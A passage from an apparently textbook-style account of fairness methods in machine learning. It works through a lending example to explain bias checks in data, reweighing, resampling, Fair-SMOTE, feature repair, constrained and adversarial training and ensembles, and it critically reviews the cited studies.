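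| Fairness measurement | Labels and sensitive attributes | Gaps in the labels between groups | An early warning before training |
| Coverage measurement | The table and a minimum count | The number of records for each combination of attributes | Combinations that need more records |
| Diversity selection | A pool of records and a measure of similarity | Clusters of similar records, or a ranking | A varied subset, or a list of small groups |
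| Causal analysis | The table and knowledge of how its columns arise | A graph of which columns influence which | Paths from the sensitive attribute to the label |

Mining could show the lender that among applicants with steady jobs who wanted small loans, its officers refused 20 of 50 people in group B (40%) and 15 of 100 in group A (15%). The lender should then read those files, because the officers may have had a legitimate reason that the table omits, and a program that checks thousands of subgroups will find some large differences by chance. An advantage of mining over measures that need repayment records is that the lender knows its decision for every applicant, including those it refused.

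The simplest fairness measurement compares base rates. In the worked example they differ by 0.20, which the lender could see before training. The trained model's selection rates differed by 0.28, so the early figure was a useful warning but underestimated the gap. Shome, Cruz and van Deursen (2024), in *Data vs. Model Machine Learning Fairness Testing*, compared fairness in the data with fairness in the model over 1,600 evaluation cycles, using five datasets, four learning algorithms and two measures. As they changed the size and distribution of the training data, the two moved together roughly linearly. Checking the data can therefore catch a biased collection process without a full round of training, though any bias in the labels will also bias the check.

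The disparity between groups measured from a trained model is an unreliable estimate of the disparity in the population. In simulations from *Targeted Learning for Inference on Data Fairness* (2025), the range given by a margin of error calculated from one trained model often didn't include the true disparity. This improved only slowly as training data was added.

Coverage measurement identifies combinations of attributes with few or no records. The lender may have 400 people from group B, 40 of them under 25, and only two of those self-employed. It can then collect more records of young, self-employed people from group B, or send such applicants to a loan officer. Diversity selection is useful when a team can't keep or check everything. If the lender can verify only 500 of 10,000 old files, it can sort them into clusters of similar borrowers and draw some from each, though this won't add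 people who are missing from the files.

### Causal graphs

A causal graph has a node for each column and an arrow from each cause to its effect. For the lender, one path might run from group to district to repayment, because some districts have fewer jobs. Another might run from group to the collectors' decisions to the recorded default. Both paths can produce the same statistical gap, but the second reflects a fault in the label. People must judge which paths are acceptable, and the graph helps them judge each one separately.

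Algorithms can draft a graph by testing which columns remain associated when others are held fixed, but they often can't determine which way an arrow points. For example, "group → district → repayment" and "group ← district → repayment" both imply that group and repayment are associated overall but not among people in the same district, so no amount of data on these three columns alone can distinguish the two graphs.

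Monjezi, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of Fairness Practices*, ran three such algorithms on Adult. One left the direction of two arrows undecided, which allowed four possible graphs; another allowed 32. One undecided arrow linked gender and occupation. The researchers kept the option of an arrow from occupation to gender as a possible account of how work shapes perceptions of gender, though many analysts would rule it out because taking a job doesn't change a person's recorded sex. Someone who knows how the data arose still needs to review an automatically drawn graph.

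### Deleting the sensitive attribute

Deleting the sensitive attribute removes only its direct effect on a model's predictions. Suppose a lender has 600 applicants from group A, 60% of whom would repay, and 400 from group B, 40% of whom would repay. 80% of group A lives in the north of a city and 80% of group B in the south, each group's repayment rate is the same in both districts, and district is the only feature left. In the north, 320 of 560 applicants would repay (57%), and in the south 200 of 440 (45%). A lender that approves anyone more likely than not to repay would approve everyone in the north and refuse everyone in the south, and so approve 80% of group A and 20% of group B without using the group column.

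Real tables contain many weak proxies for protected attributes, and these proxies are more informative together. Deleting them all can remove much of the information that predicts repayment. *Navigating Ensemble Configurations for Algorithmic Fairness* (2022) advises teams to collect new features that are uncorrelated with protected attributes, but describes the most predictive features in its experiments as probably highly correlated with those attributes.

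Deleting a sensitive attribute can widen a fairness gap. Monjezi and colleagues generated data from different causal graphs of the Adult dataset and trained models with and without gender. Dropping gender reduced the equal opportunity difference by 0.13 under one graph and increased it by 0.09 under another. Their program searched for conflicting cases, so these results don't show how often deletion widens the gap. A team that erases the attribute also loses the ability to measure gaps with it. If the law permits, the team can instead keep the attribute only for fairness checks and exclude it from the model.

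Black and colleagues recount that investigators of Upstart's lending model built models from many combinations of features and used race only to compare the results. The investigators avoided standard fairness algorithms, apparently because using race to shape a model carried legal risk. They found a less discriminatory model with somewhat lower predictive performance, but the search took so long that Upstart had already updated its own model.

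### Routine cleaning steps

Ordinary cleaning also affects fairness. Biswas and Rajan (2021), in *Fair Preprocessing*, examined 37 real pipelines (sequences of preparation steps that end in a classifier) on five datasets. They removed one step at a time, or replaced it if the pipeline could not run without it, then retrained and counted whose predictions changed. They repeated each comparison ten times. In one German Credit pipeline, keeping only the best-scoring features changed the prediction from good to bad credit for 3.6% of men and 1.1% of women, so the step favored women. (The sex column in that dataset is unreliable, which weakens this example.)

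Keeping a fixed number or percentage of top features often increased unfairness. Dropping only features that failed a statistical test had little effect, although Monjezi and colleagues found that this could also widen gaps on altered versions of the Adult dataset.

Scaling, which puts columns such as age and income on comparable ranges, was mostly harmless. But the same scaling method had opposite effects in two German Credit pipelines, one with a random forest and the other a nearest-neighbors model. A nearest-neighbors model classifies people by their distance from past cases, so rescaling a column changes which past cases count as near.

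The evidence on incomplete rows is contradictory. Biswas and Rajan found that dropping them introduced bias, while filling the gaps with a mean, median or most common value was fairer. They saw this mainly in a small and odd test of fairness, predicting which of 891 *Titanic* passengers survived from data in which 20% of the rows were incomplete.

Bhatti, Sandrock and Nienkemper-Swanepoel (2025), in *The influence of missing data mechanisms and simple missing data handling techniques*, found that dropping incomplete rows was fairer on average than filling the gaps. They took complete versions of Adult, COMPAS and German Credit and deleted values at random, more often for disadvantaged groups, or depending on the value itself. They then compared dropping rows with three ways of filling the gaps, using four types of model. Filling in the most common value or copying from similar people was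 least fair. The reason the values were missing made little difference. They also cite a 2021 study by Fernando and colleagues, which found that dropping rows was fairer but less accurate on six datasets.

The newer study covers more conditions, but it doesn't settle what a lender should do. It set the rate of missing data at 50%, while only 7% of Adult's rows are incomplete, and it tested every model on complete records. A lender also has to decide about applicants with incomplete files, and dropping incomplete rows from the training data doesn't provide a way to score those applicants. The lender should try both approaches and check the results for incomplete applications separately.

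### Datasheets and missing outcomes

A datasheet is a form in which a dataset's creators record its origins, including how they collected it, so that later users can foresee problems. The lender might note in its datasheet that collectors treated late payers differently before 2022, which no statistical test on the table would reveal. As of 2023, Black and colleagues knew of preliminary evaluations of datasheets, but none that tested whether datasheets prevent mistakes when a team builds a real model.

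The most important entry on the lender's datasheet would concern the applicants it refused. The worked example assumed that the lender knows who would have repaid. In practice, a lender that had used its current model to choose borrowers would know the outcomes only for the 518 of 1,000 applicants it approved. The 482 it refused include 110 who would have repaid.

| Records used | Group A repays | Group B repays | Gap |
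| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All applicants (unknown to the lender) | 60% | 40% | 20 points |
| Approved applicants only | 81% | 74% | 7 points |
| All applicants, counting the refused as defaulters | 51% | 26% | 25 points |

Both tables the lender can build give the wrong gap, and nothing in either table reveals the error. Mining and coverage checks can show that refusals fell heavily on group B, but not which refusals were mistakes. Methods for filling in missing values would guess the outcomes of refused applicants from those of approved ones, who may differ in ways the features don't record. The lender could check how refused applicants repaid loans from other companies, though those loans had different terms and some applicants got none. Approving a small random sample of applicants remains the direct way to learn how refused applicants would have repaid the lender's own loans.

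## Data preparation: reweighting, resampling and transforming the training data

After inspecting the training data, a team can change it to weaken the link between group membership and outcome. The team can reweight rows, add or remove them, or transform their contents. These pre-processing methods work with most learning algorithms, but they affect the model's decisions only indirectly, so a gap between groups can remain.

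### Reweighing

Reweighing changes only how much each record counts in training, not its contents. A record with a weight of 1.3 counts 1.3 times as much as one with a weight of 1. Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, set the weights so that group and label become statistically independent, so a person's group no longer helps to predict the label.

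Under independence, each combination of group and label would contain a share P(group) × P(label) of all people. Dividing this by the actual share gives the weight:

weight = P(group) × P(label) / P(group, label).

In the lending example, 60% of applicants are in group A and 52% of all applicants repay. If group and repayment were independent, 0.60 × 0.52 = 31.2% of applicants, or 312 people, would be repayers in group A. The table has 360, so each repayer in group A gets a weight of 312/360 = 0.867.

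| Group and label | Applicants | Expected under independence | Weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A, repaid | 360 | 312 | 0.867 |
| A, defaulted | 240 | 288 | 1.2 |
| B, repaid | 160 | 208 | 1.3 |
| B, defaulted | 240 | 192 | 0.8 |

The weighted base rates are 312/600 in group A and 208/400 in group B, both 52%.

If the lender had repayment records only for the 518 applicants it approved, the weights would range from just 0.81 to 1.09.

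Any algorithm that counts records or adds up errors can use such weights. AIF360, an open-source fairness toolkit from IBM, includes the method.

### Why a gap can remain

Reweighing can neutralize a pure proxy. In the earlier example of a divided city, it brings the weighted repayment rate to 52% in both districts, so district no longer helps a model predict repayment.

Reweighting has much less effect on a feature that predicts repayment within each group. Suppose 70% of repayers and 40% of defaulters in group A have a high income, compared with 50% and 20% in group B. Without weights, 70% of high-income applicants and 36% of the others repay. With weights, the figures are 68% and 38%. A lender that approves anyone more likely than not to repay makes the same decisions either way, approving all 348 high-income people in group A (58% of the group) and all 128 in group B (32%).

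The weights also change only the training data, so real applicants in the two groups still repay at rates of 60% and 40%. If the trained model approves 80% of repayers and 20% of defaulters in each group, its selection rates are equal on the weighted data but 56% and 44% among real applicants.

An alternative is to try many sets of weights and keep those that produce good models. Saini, Hernandez and colleagues (2025) did this with a genetic algorithm in *Evolved Sample Weights for Bias Mitigation*. The algorithm started with 20 random sets, trained a model with each, and then combined and slightly altered the sets whose models had the best trade-offs between predictive performance and fairness. It tried 1,000 sets over 50 rounds.

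They compared these evolved weights with the formula's weights and with equal weights on 11 datasets, using random forests throughout. The table shows the number of datasets on which the evolved weights gave significantly better trade-offs than both alternatives.

| Performance goal | Fairness goal: equal selection rates | Fairness goal: similar false negative rates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | 10 of 11 | 2 of 11 |
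| Ranking people correctly (AUROC) | 7 of 11 | 5 of 11 |

The benefit therefore depended heavily on the fairness goal. Saini and colleagues suggest that equal selection rates are easier to reach partly because a model can get there by treating people worse. In their toy example, one group's selection rate falls from 0.75 to 0.25 while the other's stays at zero. Nobody is better off, even though the gap shrinks and accuracy is unchanged.

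The formula's weights did no better than equal weights under either fairness goal. But each method was judged only by the best of 1,000 models, so the weights may still change a typical model's gap. The best models were also chosen by their results on the test data, which a team can't do if it wants an unbiased test before launch.

### Changing labels and resampling rows

A more intrusive method, which Kamiran and Calders call massaging, changes some of the labels. The number to change in each group is

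M = (gap in base rates) × n_A × n_B / n = 0.20 × 600 × 400 / 1,000 = 48.

The lender would record 48 defaulters in group B as having repaid and 48 repayers in group A as having defaulted, which would again make both base rates 52%. It would choose these people by training a preliminary model and taking the defaulters in group B with the highest scores and the repayers in group A with the lowest, since these are the most borderline cases.

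Changing labels requires an assumption about what should have happened. If the original labels are right, a model that learned the new ones perfectly would misclassify 96 of the 1,000 applicants. If debt collectors treated group B unfairly, some of the changes will correct wrong labels. But the preliminary model learned from the same records, so its predictions can't separate the defaults that collectors caused from the rest. Kamiran and Calders accept that accuracy is a debatable goal when the labels come from a biased process. They still measured it against the original labels, because any alternative would require assumptions about which labels were wrong.

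Resampling reaches the same totals without changing any labels. The lender drops 48 repayers from group A and 48 defaulters from group B, and duplicates 48 defaulters from A and 48 repayers from B. It can pick them at random or start with borderline cases. Resampling suits algorithms that can't use weights.

Kamiran and Calders found in their experiments that massaging and the borderline version of resampling effectively reduced the gap in selection rates with minimal loss of accuracy. They altered only the training data and tested on unaltered records.

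Reweighing and resampling rest on an assumption similar to the one behind relabeling, although they look more neutral. The assumption, which also underlies statistical parity, is that the favorable outcome should be equally common in both groups. A lender that trusts its labels has less reason to accept it.

### Synthetic people

A team can also generate new rows instead of duplicating existing ones. SMOTE, a widely used method from 2002, creates synthetic records that lie between similar real ones until both labels are equally common. *Bias in Machine Learning Software* (Chakraborty, Majumder and Menzies, 2021) found that SMOTE usually increased unfairness because it ignores group membership. In the Adult dataset, for example, 86% of high earners are men, so the high earners SMOTE adds are mostly men.

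Their alternative, Fair-SMOTE, balances group and label together:

1. Split the training data by group and label. The lender gets sets of 360, 240, 160 and 240 people.
2. Enlarge every set to the size of the largest. The lender adds 120 defaulters to each group and 200 repayers to group B.
3. To create each synthetic person, pick a real one at random and find the two most similar people in the same set. Copy text values from any of the three, and shift most numbers by part of the difference between the neighbors.
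4. Train a logistic regression (a model that adds up weighted features) on the enlarged table. Switch each person's recorded group and delete everyone whose prediction changes.
5. Train the final model on the remaining records.

The fourth step is a form of situation testing, named after legal investigations that send matched pairs of applicants to the same employer. Chakraborty and colleagues treat a changed prediction as a sign that the label is biased. In the original datasets, 3% to 19% of rows failed the test.

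But the test measures how the model behaves, which is weak evidence of whether a label is right. In a standard logistic regression, switching the group moves everyone's underlying score by the same amount, so the prediction changes only for people near the threshold. Removing those people can delete borderline applicants with correct labels and keep clear-cut cases with wrong ones.

These were the results for logistic regression on Adult, with sex as the sensitive attribute:

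| Training data | Statistical parity difference | Equal opportunity difference | Accuracy | True positive rate | False positive rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 0.21 | 0.24 | 83% | 42% | 7% |
| SMOTE | 0.33 | 0.37 | 70% | 70% | 25% |
| Fair-SMOTE | 0.03 | 0.02 | 73% | 71% | 25% |

Accuracy fell by 10 points, so Chakraborty and colleagues were too generous in concluding that fairness need not reduce performance. They relied mainly on the higher true positive rate and on F1, which combines that rate with precision. Most of the drop in accuracy probably came from balancing the labels, because plain SMOTE reduced accuracy even more. Only 24% of people in the Adult dataset have high incomes, so a model trained on equal numbers of high and low earners predicts high incomes too often.

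The loss of accuracy varied with the model and the data. A random forest on Adult lost 5 points of accuracy and still had a statistical parity difference of 0.10. On COMPAS, balancing the data by sex lowered the accuracy of logistic regression from 64% to 55%, which is about as accurate as predicting that nobody will reoffend.

Another objection is that the synthetic people may be unrealistic. In the lender's enlarged table, 200 of the 360 repayers in group B would be synthetic, all derived from the same 160 real people, so they add no facts about kinds of borrowers the lender has never seen. Mixing columns can also produce odd combinations, such as one person's job title with another's type of employer. Chakraborty and colleagues reply that each synthetic record stays close to real neighbors and so preserves the relationships between columns. They tested on real records, which would expose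 serious distortion, but not for people too rare to appear in the test data.

### Text rewritten by a language model

Language models offer a more flexible way to generate records, at least for text. In *LLM-Guided Synthetic Augmentation (LGSA) for Mitigating Bias in AI Systems*, Karri and Mallireddy (2025) used GPT-4 to rewrite sentences about men to be about women, or the reverse, keeping the meaning and label. Their procedure then discards rewrites that are ungrammatical, toxic, nearly identical to others or inconsistent with the label, and people check about 5% of the rest.

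The experiment was very small in scope. A classifier had to detect whether a short sentence mentioned "cash".

| Training data | Accuracy | Accuracy on male sentences | Accuracy on female sentences | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 96.7% | 98.6% | 91.3% | 7.2 points |
| With pronouns and names swapped | 95.6% | 96.3% | 95.6% | 0.7 points |
| With GPT-4 rewrites | 99.1% | 98.1% | 100% | 1.9 points |

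The simple swap left a smaller gap than the GPT-4 rewrites did. The higher accuracy with the rewrites is also hard to interpret, because the two models were apparently tested on different data. The reported figures imply that about 74% of the test sentences were male for the original model and about 47% for the GPT-4 version. If rewrites of training sentences ended up in the test data, the task also became easier.

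The study covered only gender, and its results provide little evidence about loan applications. Rewriting can also introduce new assumptions. In one of Karri and Mallireddy's illustrations, a bride's wedding dress becomes a groom's tie. For a loan applicant, the model would have to determine whether moving someone from group A to group B should also change their income or address. Counterfactual fairness faces the same difficulty.

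### Side effects on other attributes

Balancing a table by one attribute can worsen a gap on another. Xiao, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness Is Not Just Ethical*, applied Fair-SMOTE to five datasets with two sensitive attributes each, using six types of model. On average, the equal opportunity difference fell by 29% for the attribute they balanced and rose by 50% for the other. The statistical parity difference for the other attribute rose by 97%. (Some of these gaps were small to begin with, which makes the percentages look dramatic.)

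This can happen because synthetic records copy every column. If most creditworthy people in group B are over 40, most of the 200 synthetic repayers will be too, and age may be more strongly correlated with repayment in the new table than in the old one.

One remedy is to balance the data by sex and race at once. When Chakraborty and colleagues balanced the Adult dataset by sex, race and income together, the statistical parity difference for logistic regression fell from 0.21 to 0.09 by sex and from 0.16 to 0.08 by race. Balancing by sex alone had reduced the gap by sex further, to 0.03. Each added attribute also splits the data into smaller groups, leaving fewer real people's records to copy in each.

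Xiao and colleagues propose correlation tuning, which changes only the recorded group of some people. It re-records some members of the favored group who have the favorable label as members of the other group, until group and label are uncorrelated. The lender would move 100 of the 360 repayers in group A to group B, leaving 260 repayers and 240 defaulters in each. A second version searches for the number of changes that gives the best combination of accuracy and fairness, so that it can also offset the effect of proxies.

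On average, the second version reduced the statistical parity difference by 47% and the equal opportunity difference by 51%. It changed gaps on the other attribute by less than 1%. For logistic regression on Adult, the true positive rate for women rose from 18% to 36%, while accuracy fell from 82% to 81%.

However, the method changes only the group column, so it has no effect on a model that doesn't use that column. It trains the model to favor membership in group B, so the lender needs to know each applicant's group when it makes the decision. Kamiran and Calders designed their methods to avoid needing this information at decision time, partly for legal reasons. The altered rows are also inaccurate records of people, and Xiao and colleagues advise using them only for training.

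### Changing the features

The methods so far leave features such as income and savings as they are, or generate similar ones. In *Certifying and removing disparate impact*, Feldman, Friedler and colleagues (2014) instead altered the features so that they no longer reveal a person's group. They reasoned that if nobody can predict group from the features, no model that uses only those features can treat the groups very differently.

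Their method, the disparate impact remover, ranks people within their own group on each feature. It then replaces each value with the median of the values at that rank across all groups, which for two groups is the midpoint. In their invented example, women's test scores average 550 with a standard deviation of 100, and men's average 400 with a standard deviation of 50. A woman with 750 and a man with 500 are both two standard deviations above their group's average, so both get 625. The order within each group stays the same, and the two groups now have identical distributions.

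A team can also move values only part of the way:

new value = (1 − λ) × original value + λ × common value,

where λ runs from 0 (no repair) to 1 (full repair).

Repair reduced predictive quality much more on some datasets than on others. Feldman and colleagues measured this quality as the average of the accuracy rates for the two labels, so random guessing scores 50%. Full repair reduced it from about 74% to 72% on Adult, with gender as the sensitive attribute. On German Credit, with applicants divided at age 25, it fell from about 72% to 50%, leaving the repaired data practically useless for prediction. Repairing Adult for race and gender together reduced predictive quality about as much as whichever separate repair reduced it more.

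The method handles only features with a natural order, so the researchers dropped columns such as occupation. It also repairs each feature separately, which can leave differences in how features combine. For example, high earners might have large debts in group A and small ones in group B. After repair, income and debt would each have the same distribution in both groups, but a model that used both could still partly tell the groups apart. The lender would also have to repair each new applicant's values, which requires knowing the applicant's group.

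Learned fair representations, which Richard Zemel and colleagues introduced in 2013, replace the whole row. The method learns a small set of typical profiles and describes each person by how closely they match each one. Training balances three goals: the new description should let a program reconstruct the original features, it should predict the label, and the average match with each profile should be the same in both groups. Feldman and colleagues compared this method with their own repair on Adult and German Credit, and theirs was more accurate at the same level of fairness. Their classifier setup may explain some of that advantage, since their logistic regression was already fairer and more accurate than the comparison baseline before any repair.

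Two groups can have the same average score but different approval rates. If half of group A scores 0.9 and half scores 0.1, while everyone in group B scores 0.5, both groups average 0.5. A lender with an approval threshold of 0.6 would approve half of group A and nobody in group B.

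## Model building: constraints, penalties, adversaries and ensembles

An ordinary learning algorithm picks the formula that makes the fewest errors, even when the training data has been altered. In model building, the team changes what the algorithm minimizes. The resulting model may, for example, rely less on an applicant's district and more on their savings. But this does not change the prediction target or the labels.

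Most research on reducing bias focuses on model building. Hort and colleagues found 212 publications that changed the learning procedure, 123 that changed the data and 56 that changed a trained model's outputs, with some publications doing more than one. The catalog by Voria and colleagues lists four practices for model building: regularization, adversarial learning, ensembles and a loose category called focused learning strategies.

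### Putting a price on the gap

The simplest approach is to minimize

error + λ × gap,

where the team chooses λ, the price of unfairness. The lender's present model has an error of 0.218 and a selection gap of 0.28. Suppose another possible model has an error of 0.235 and a gap of 0.10. If λ is zero, the present model wins. The alternative has the lower total when

0.235 + 0.10λ < 0.218 + 0.28λ, or λ > 0.017/0.18 ≈ 0.094.

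At that value of λ, narrowing the gap by one percentage point offsets about one extra wrong decision per 1,000 applicants. Few organizations know beforehand how many extra errors they would accept for a smaller gap, so a team usually trains models at several values of λ and compares them.

The gap itself is awkward to minimize. Many learning algorithms improve a model through a long series of tiny adjustments, and a tiny adjustment usually changes nobody's decision, so the gap doesn't move. The added term, called a regularization term, therefore often measures something smoother. The prejudice remover, an early method by Toshihiro Kamishima and colleagues, penalizes the mutual information between the prediction and the group:

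Σ P(ŷ, s) × ln [P(ŷ, s) / (P(ŷ) × P(s))],

summed over both predictions and both groups. This is zero when the prediction reveals nothing about the group, and about 0.04 for the present model's decisions. During training, the method calculates it from average predicted probabilities, which respond to small adjustments. As with learned fair representations, equal averages don't guarantee equal approval rates.

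### Constraints as a game

Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018) object in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* that methods of this kind often enforce a weaker condition than the team wants, and work only with particular types of model. In their method, the team sets a limit on the gap between groups and an algorithm finds the penalty needed to stay within it. The method works with any type of model that accepts weights on its training records.

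The method is a game between two programs, a learner and a pricer:

1. The learner trains the model with the lowest total cost at current prices. At first only errors have a cost, so this is an ordinary model.
2. The pricer measures the gap on the training data. If the model approves too few people in group B, the pricer makes approvals cheaper in B and more expensive in A.
3. The learner trains a new model at the new prices. The rounds continue until neither program could gain more than a small amount by changing its choice.

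Suppose a wrong decision adds 1 to the loss, and the pricer has set a discount of 0.3 for approving anyone in group B and a surcharge of 0.2 for approving anyone in group A. (The two must balance across all applicants: 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.6 × 0.2.) For a repayer in B, refusal adds 1 to the loss and approval subtracts 0.3, so the two differ by 1.3, which becomes the record's weight in training.

| Group and label | Weight in this round | Weight from reweighing |
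| --- | --- | --- |
| A, repaid | 0.8 | 0.867 |
| A, defaulted | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| B, repaid | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| B, defaulted | 0.7 | 0.8 |

The weights closely resemble those from Kamiran and Calders's reweighing formula, which sets them once from the data alone. The game instead keeps changing them until the models' decisions meet the limit. If the discount rose above 1, the learner would count approval as correct even for recorded defaulters in group B.

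With these penalties, a model that uses the group column would approve people in group A who are more than 60% likely to repay and people in group B who are more than 35% likely. Without that column, it cannot apply two thresholds, so it has to give more weight to features that favor group B. The lender then needs to know people's groups only during training, not when deciding on a new applicant.

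The final product is usually a mixture of models from different rounds. Suppose one model has a gap of 0.15 in favor of group A and another has a gap of 0.05 in favor of group B. Using the first for a random quarter of applicants and the second for the rest gives an average gap of zero. But two identical applicants can receive different decisions by chance, and a lender would struggle to justify this to the applicant it refused.

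The researchers therefore also offer a version that tries a grid of penalty weights and keeps one model. With two groups, statistical parity has only one weight to vary. With four groups, statistical parity has three weights and equalized odds has six, which creates too many combinations to search.

*BiMi Sheets* (2025), a proposal for standard information sheets on bias mitigation methods, points out that the gap between two groups can be twice the limit the team sets. The method compares each group with the average for all applicants, and one group can be above that average while the other is below it. A lender that wants a gap of at most 0.05 should therefore set the limit at 0.025.

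The method can enforce statistical parity, equal opportunity and equalized odds, but not predictive parity, the measure Northpointe used to defend COMPAS. This is because predictive parity concerns only the people a model selects, and that set changes with every new model. *A Generalised Exponentiated Gradient Approach to Enhance Fairness* (2026) extends the method to tasks with more than two classes, such as deciding whether to approve a loan applicant, refuse them or refer them to a loan officer.

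In 2018, Agarwal and colleagues tested the original method on Adult, COMPAS, a dataset of 20,649 law students' bar exam results and a Dutch census dataset on occupations. They used logistic regression and boosted decision trees. The method greatly reduced the gaps with little loss of accuracy, except on the Dutch data, where the error rate rose noticeably. Reweighing often left a substantial gap.

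### A second model that guesses the group

Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell train two models at once in *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning* (2018). The predictor estimates the label, and the adversary estimates each person's group from the predictor's output. Training adjusts the predictor to make its estimates more accurate and the adversary's less accurate.

For example, an adversary that saw only the lender's current decisions could guess group A for everyone approved and group B for everyone refused. It would be right about 378 + 260 = 638 of the 1,000 applicants, compared with 600 if it always guessed A. If the selection rates were equal, the decisions would not help it do better than 600.

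The team chooses a fairness measure by choosing what the adversary receives:

| Measure | What the adversary receives |
| --- | --- |
| Statistical parity | The predictor's output |
| Equalized odds | The output and the true label |
| Equal opportunity | The output, only for people whose true label is favorable |

At each step, training moves the predictor's weights W in the direction opposite to

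∇L_P − proj(∇L_P onto ∇L_A) − α∇L_A.

L_P is the predictor's error, L_A is the adversary's error, and ∇ gives the direction in which changing W increases an error fastest. ∇L_P improves the prediction. The projection removes the part of that improvement that would affect the adversary. The last term increases the adversary's error, and α sets how strongly.

On Adult, with logistic regression as the predictor, the method nearly achieved equalized odds between men and women, and accuracy fell only from 86.0% to 84.5%. The counts behind this result are less encouraging:

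| | Ordinary model | With adversary |
| --- | --- | --- |
| High-earning women identified (of 590) | 325 | 327 |
| High-earning men identified (of 3,256) | 2,062 | 1,840 |
| Low-earning women predicted to earn a lot (of 4,831) | 120 | 313 |
| Low-earning men predicted to earn a lot (of 7,604) | 697 | 533 |

The gap in true positive rates shrank from 8 percentage points to 1, but almost entirely because the model became worse at identifying high-earning men. It found only two more high-earning women. A minimum true positive rate for each group, like the one in the lender's requirement, would guard against this outcome.

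An experiment with artificial data shows how such a model can reach equal selection rates. The features were group membership and a measurement correlated with it. An ordinary model gave each a weight of about 0.7. With the adversary, the weight on group membership became about −0.6, so the model used group membership to cancel out the proxy. A lender barred from using group membership in its decisions could not use that model.

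A related problem can occur without the group column. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, notes that a model can favor a group on one feature and penalize it on another, so the biases cancel out in the totals. Equal selection rates therefore don't prove that a model judges both groups by the same criteria.

Zhang and colleagues also applied the method to word embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers. They used the embeddings to complete the analogy "he is to she as doctor is to …". Before training with the adversary, the top answers were "nurse", "nanny" and "fiancée". Afterward they were "nurse", "obstetrician" and "pediatrician". "Nurse" stayed first because it was the closest word to "doctor" in those embeddings anyway.

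Adversarial training is unstable. Zhang and colleagues call it "hard to get right and often touchy", since poor settings quickly make the algorithm diverge. Their early models of the Adult data often ended up closer to statistical parity than to equalized odds, the measure they wanted. Gradually raising α while taking smaller steps helped. They also proved that the method reaches a fair model if training converges and the adversary's error has a certain mathematical shape, but they accept that most neural networks don't meet the second condition.

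### Ensembles

An ensemble combines predictions from several models. *MAAT* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) combines an ordinary model with one trained for fairness. To train the second model, the lender would randomly remove 120 repayers in group A and 80 defaulters in group B from the training data. Both groups would then have a base rate of 50%, and the ratio of A to B would still be three to two. MAAT averages the two models' probabilities, so an applicant with 0.44 from the ordinary model and 0.60 from the other would score 0.52 and get the loan.

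*MirrorFair* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) instead trains the second model on a copy of the data in which everyone's recorded group is switched. If the ordinary model adds points for being in group A, the mirror model adds them for being in group B, and averaging the two cancels this effect, but not what both models learned from proxies. When the two models nearly agree, MirrorFair gives the favorable decision to members of the disadvantaged group whose probability is between 0.45 and 0.55. When the models disagree irregularly, it uses the higher of the two probabilities for these people. Part of its effect therefore comes from directly favoring the disadvantaged group in borderline cases, which requires knowing each applicant's group.

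Both studies used the same five datasets, repeated each test 50 times, and counted how often a method beat a baseline from the tool Fairea. Fairea creates this baseline by replacing a growing share of a model's predictions with the most common label. This narrows the fairness gap but lowers accuracy, and any sensible method should beat the baseline.

| Ensemble | Beat the baseline | Best competing method |
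| --- | --- | --- |
| MAAT | 92.2% of cases | 80.0% (of 5 methods) |
| MirrorFair | 93% of cases | 88% (of 15 methods) |

The baseline is easy to beat. To cut its selection gap from 0.28 to 0.10 this way, the lender would have to replace 64% of its decisions with approvals, and its accuracy would fall to about 61%. The alternative model with an error of 0.235 is about 15 points more accurate. A method can also beat the baseline and still reduce predictive performance. MAAT significantly improved fairness in 96.8% of the scenarios but significantly reduced predictive performance in 44.8%. The MAAT paper gives two different success rates for Fair-SMOTE, 33.3% and 41.7%, so its comparisons with other methods are not exact.

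Newer work builds fairness into the members of an ensemble or combines several predictions for each person. *Software Engineering Principles for Fairer Systems* (2025) presents GroupCART, an ensemble of decision trees. An ordinary tree divides people by whichever question best separates the labels, while GroupCART also favors questions that leave the groups mixed. In the divided city, asking for an applicant's district would separate the groups sharply, so GroupCART would tend to use another question. *Diversity Drives Fairness* (2024) addresses combinations of sensitive attributes, such as sex and race. Its method scores variants of the same person, each with a different combination, and combines the predictions.

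### Focused and multitask learning

Focused learning strategies are the most cited practice in the catalog, with 27 papers. Voria and colleagues define them as learning strategies, such as those based on clustering, that satisfy a particular definition of fairness by balancing the dependencies between sensitive and other features. For example, the lender could sort past borrowers into clusters with similar incomes and debts and require equal selection rates within each cluster. The definition also covers most of the constraints described above, so the high count is weak evidence of how well researchers have studied any one technique.

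Multitask learning trains one model for several related tasks. The catalog lists it under data preparation and gives its aim as raising average accuracy for each minority group. In one common design, each task is to make predictions for a different group, using a neural network with shared layers trained on everyone's data and a separate final layer for each group. The lender's 400 records from group B may be too few to train a good separate model. The shared network could learn how debt affects repayment from all 1,000 people, and still learn from group B's records that income relates to repayment differently where many people earn cash.

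This approach suits a gap caused by poor predictions for a small group. It doesn't equalize selection rates when base rates differ. The lender would also have to know an applicant's group to choose the final layer.

### Constraints that fail on new applicants

A model can satisfy a constraint on the training data and violate it on new people. For the reductions method, Agarwal and colleagues proved an upper bound on the additional violation. For most types of model, this bound shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of training records from the group, so it is about three times as large for a group of 40 people as for a group of 400. For equalized odds, n counts only people with the same group and label, such as the 160 people in group B who repaid.

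A very flexible model can memorize its training data, giving it a true positive rate of 1 and a false positive rate of 0 in every group. It then satisfies equalized odds on that data, however it treats new applicants. *FIFA* (2022) adjusts the training objective to account for small groups and rare labels. Adding this adjustment to the reductions method improved the predictions and how well fairness carried over to new data. A team still needs to measure the gap between groups on records it kept out of training.

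### When one group's labels are less reliable

The tax study showed that no constraint can fix a badly chosen target. Wrong labels can do more damage, because enforcing a fairness measure on them can widen the true gap between groups.

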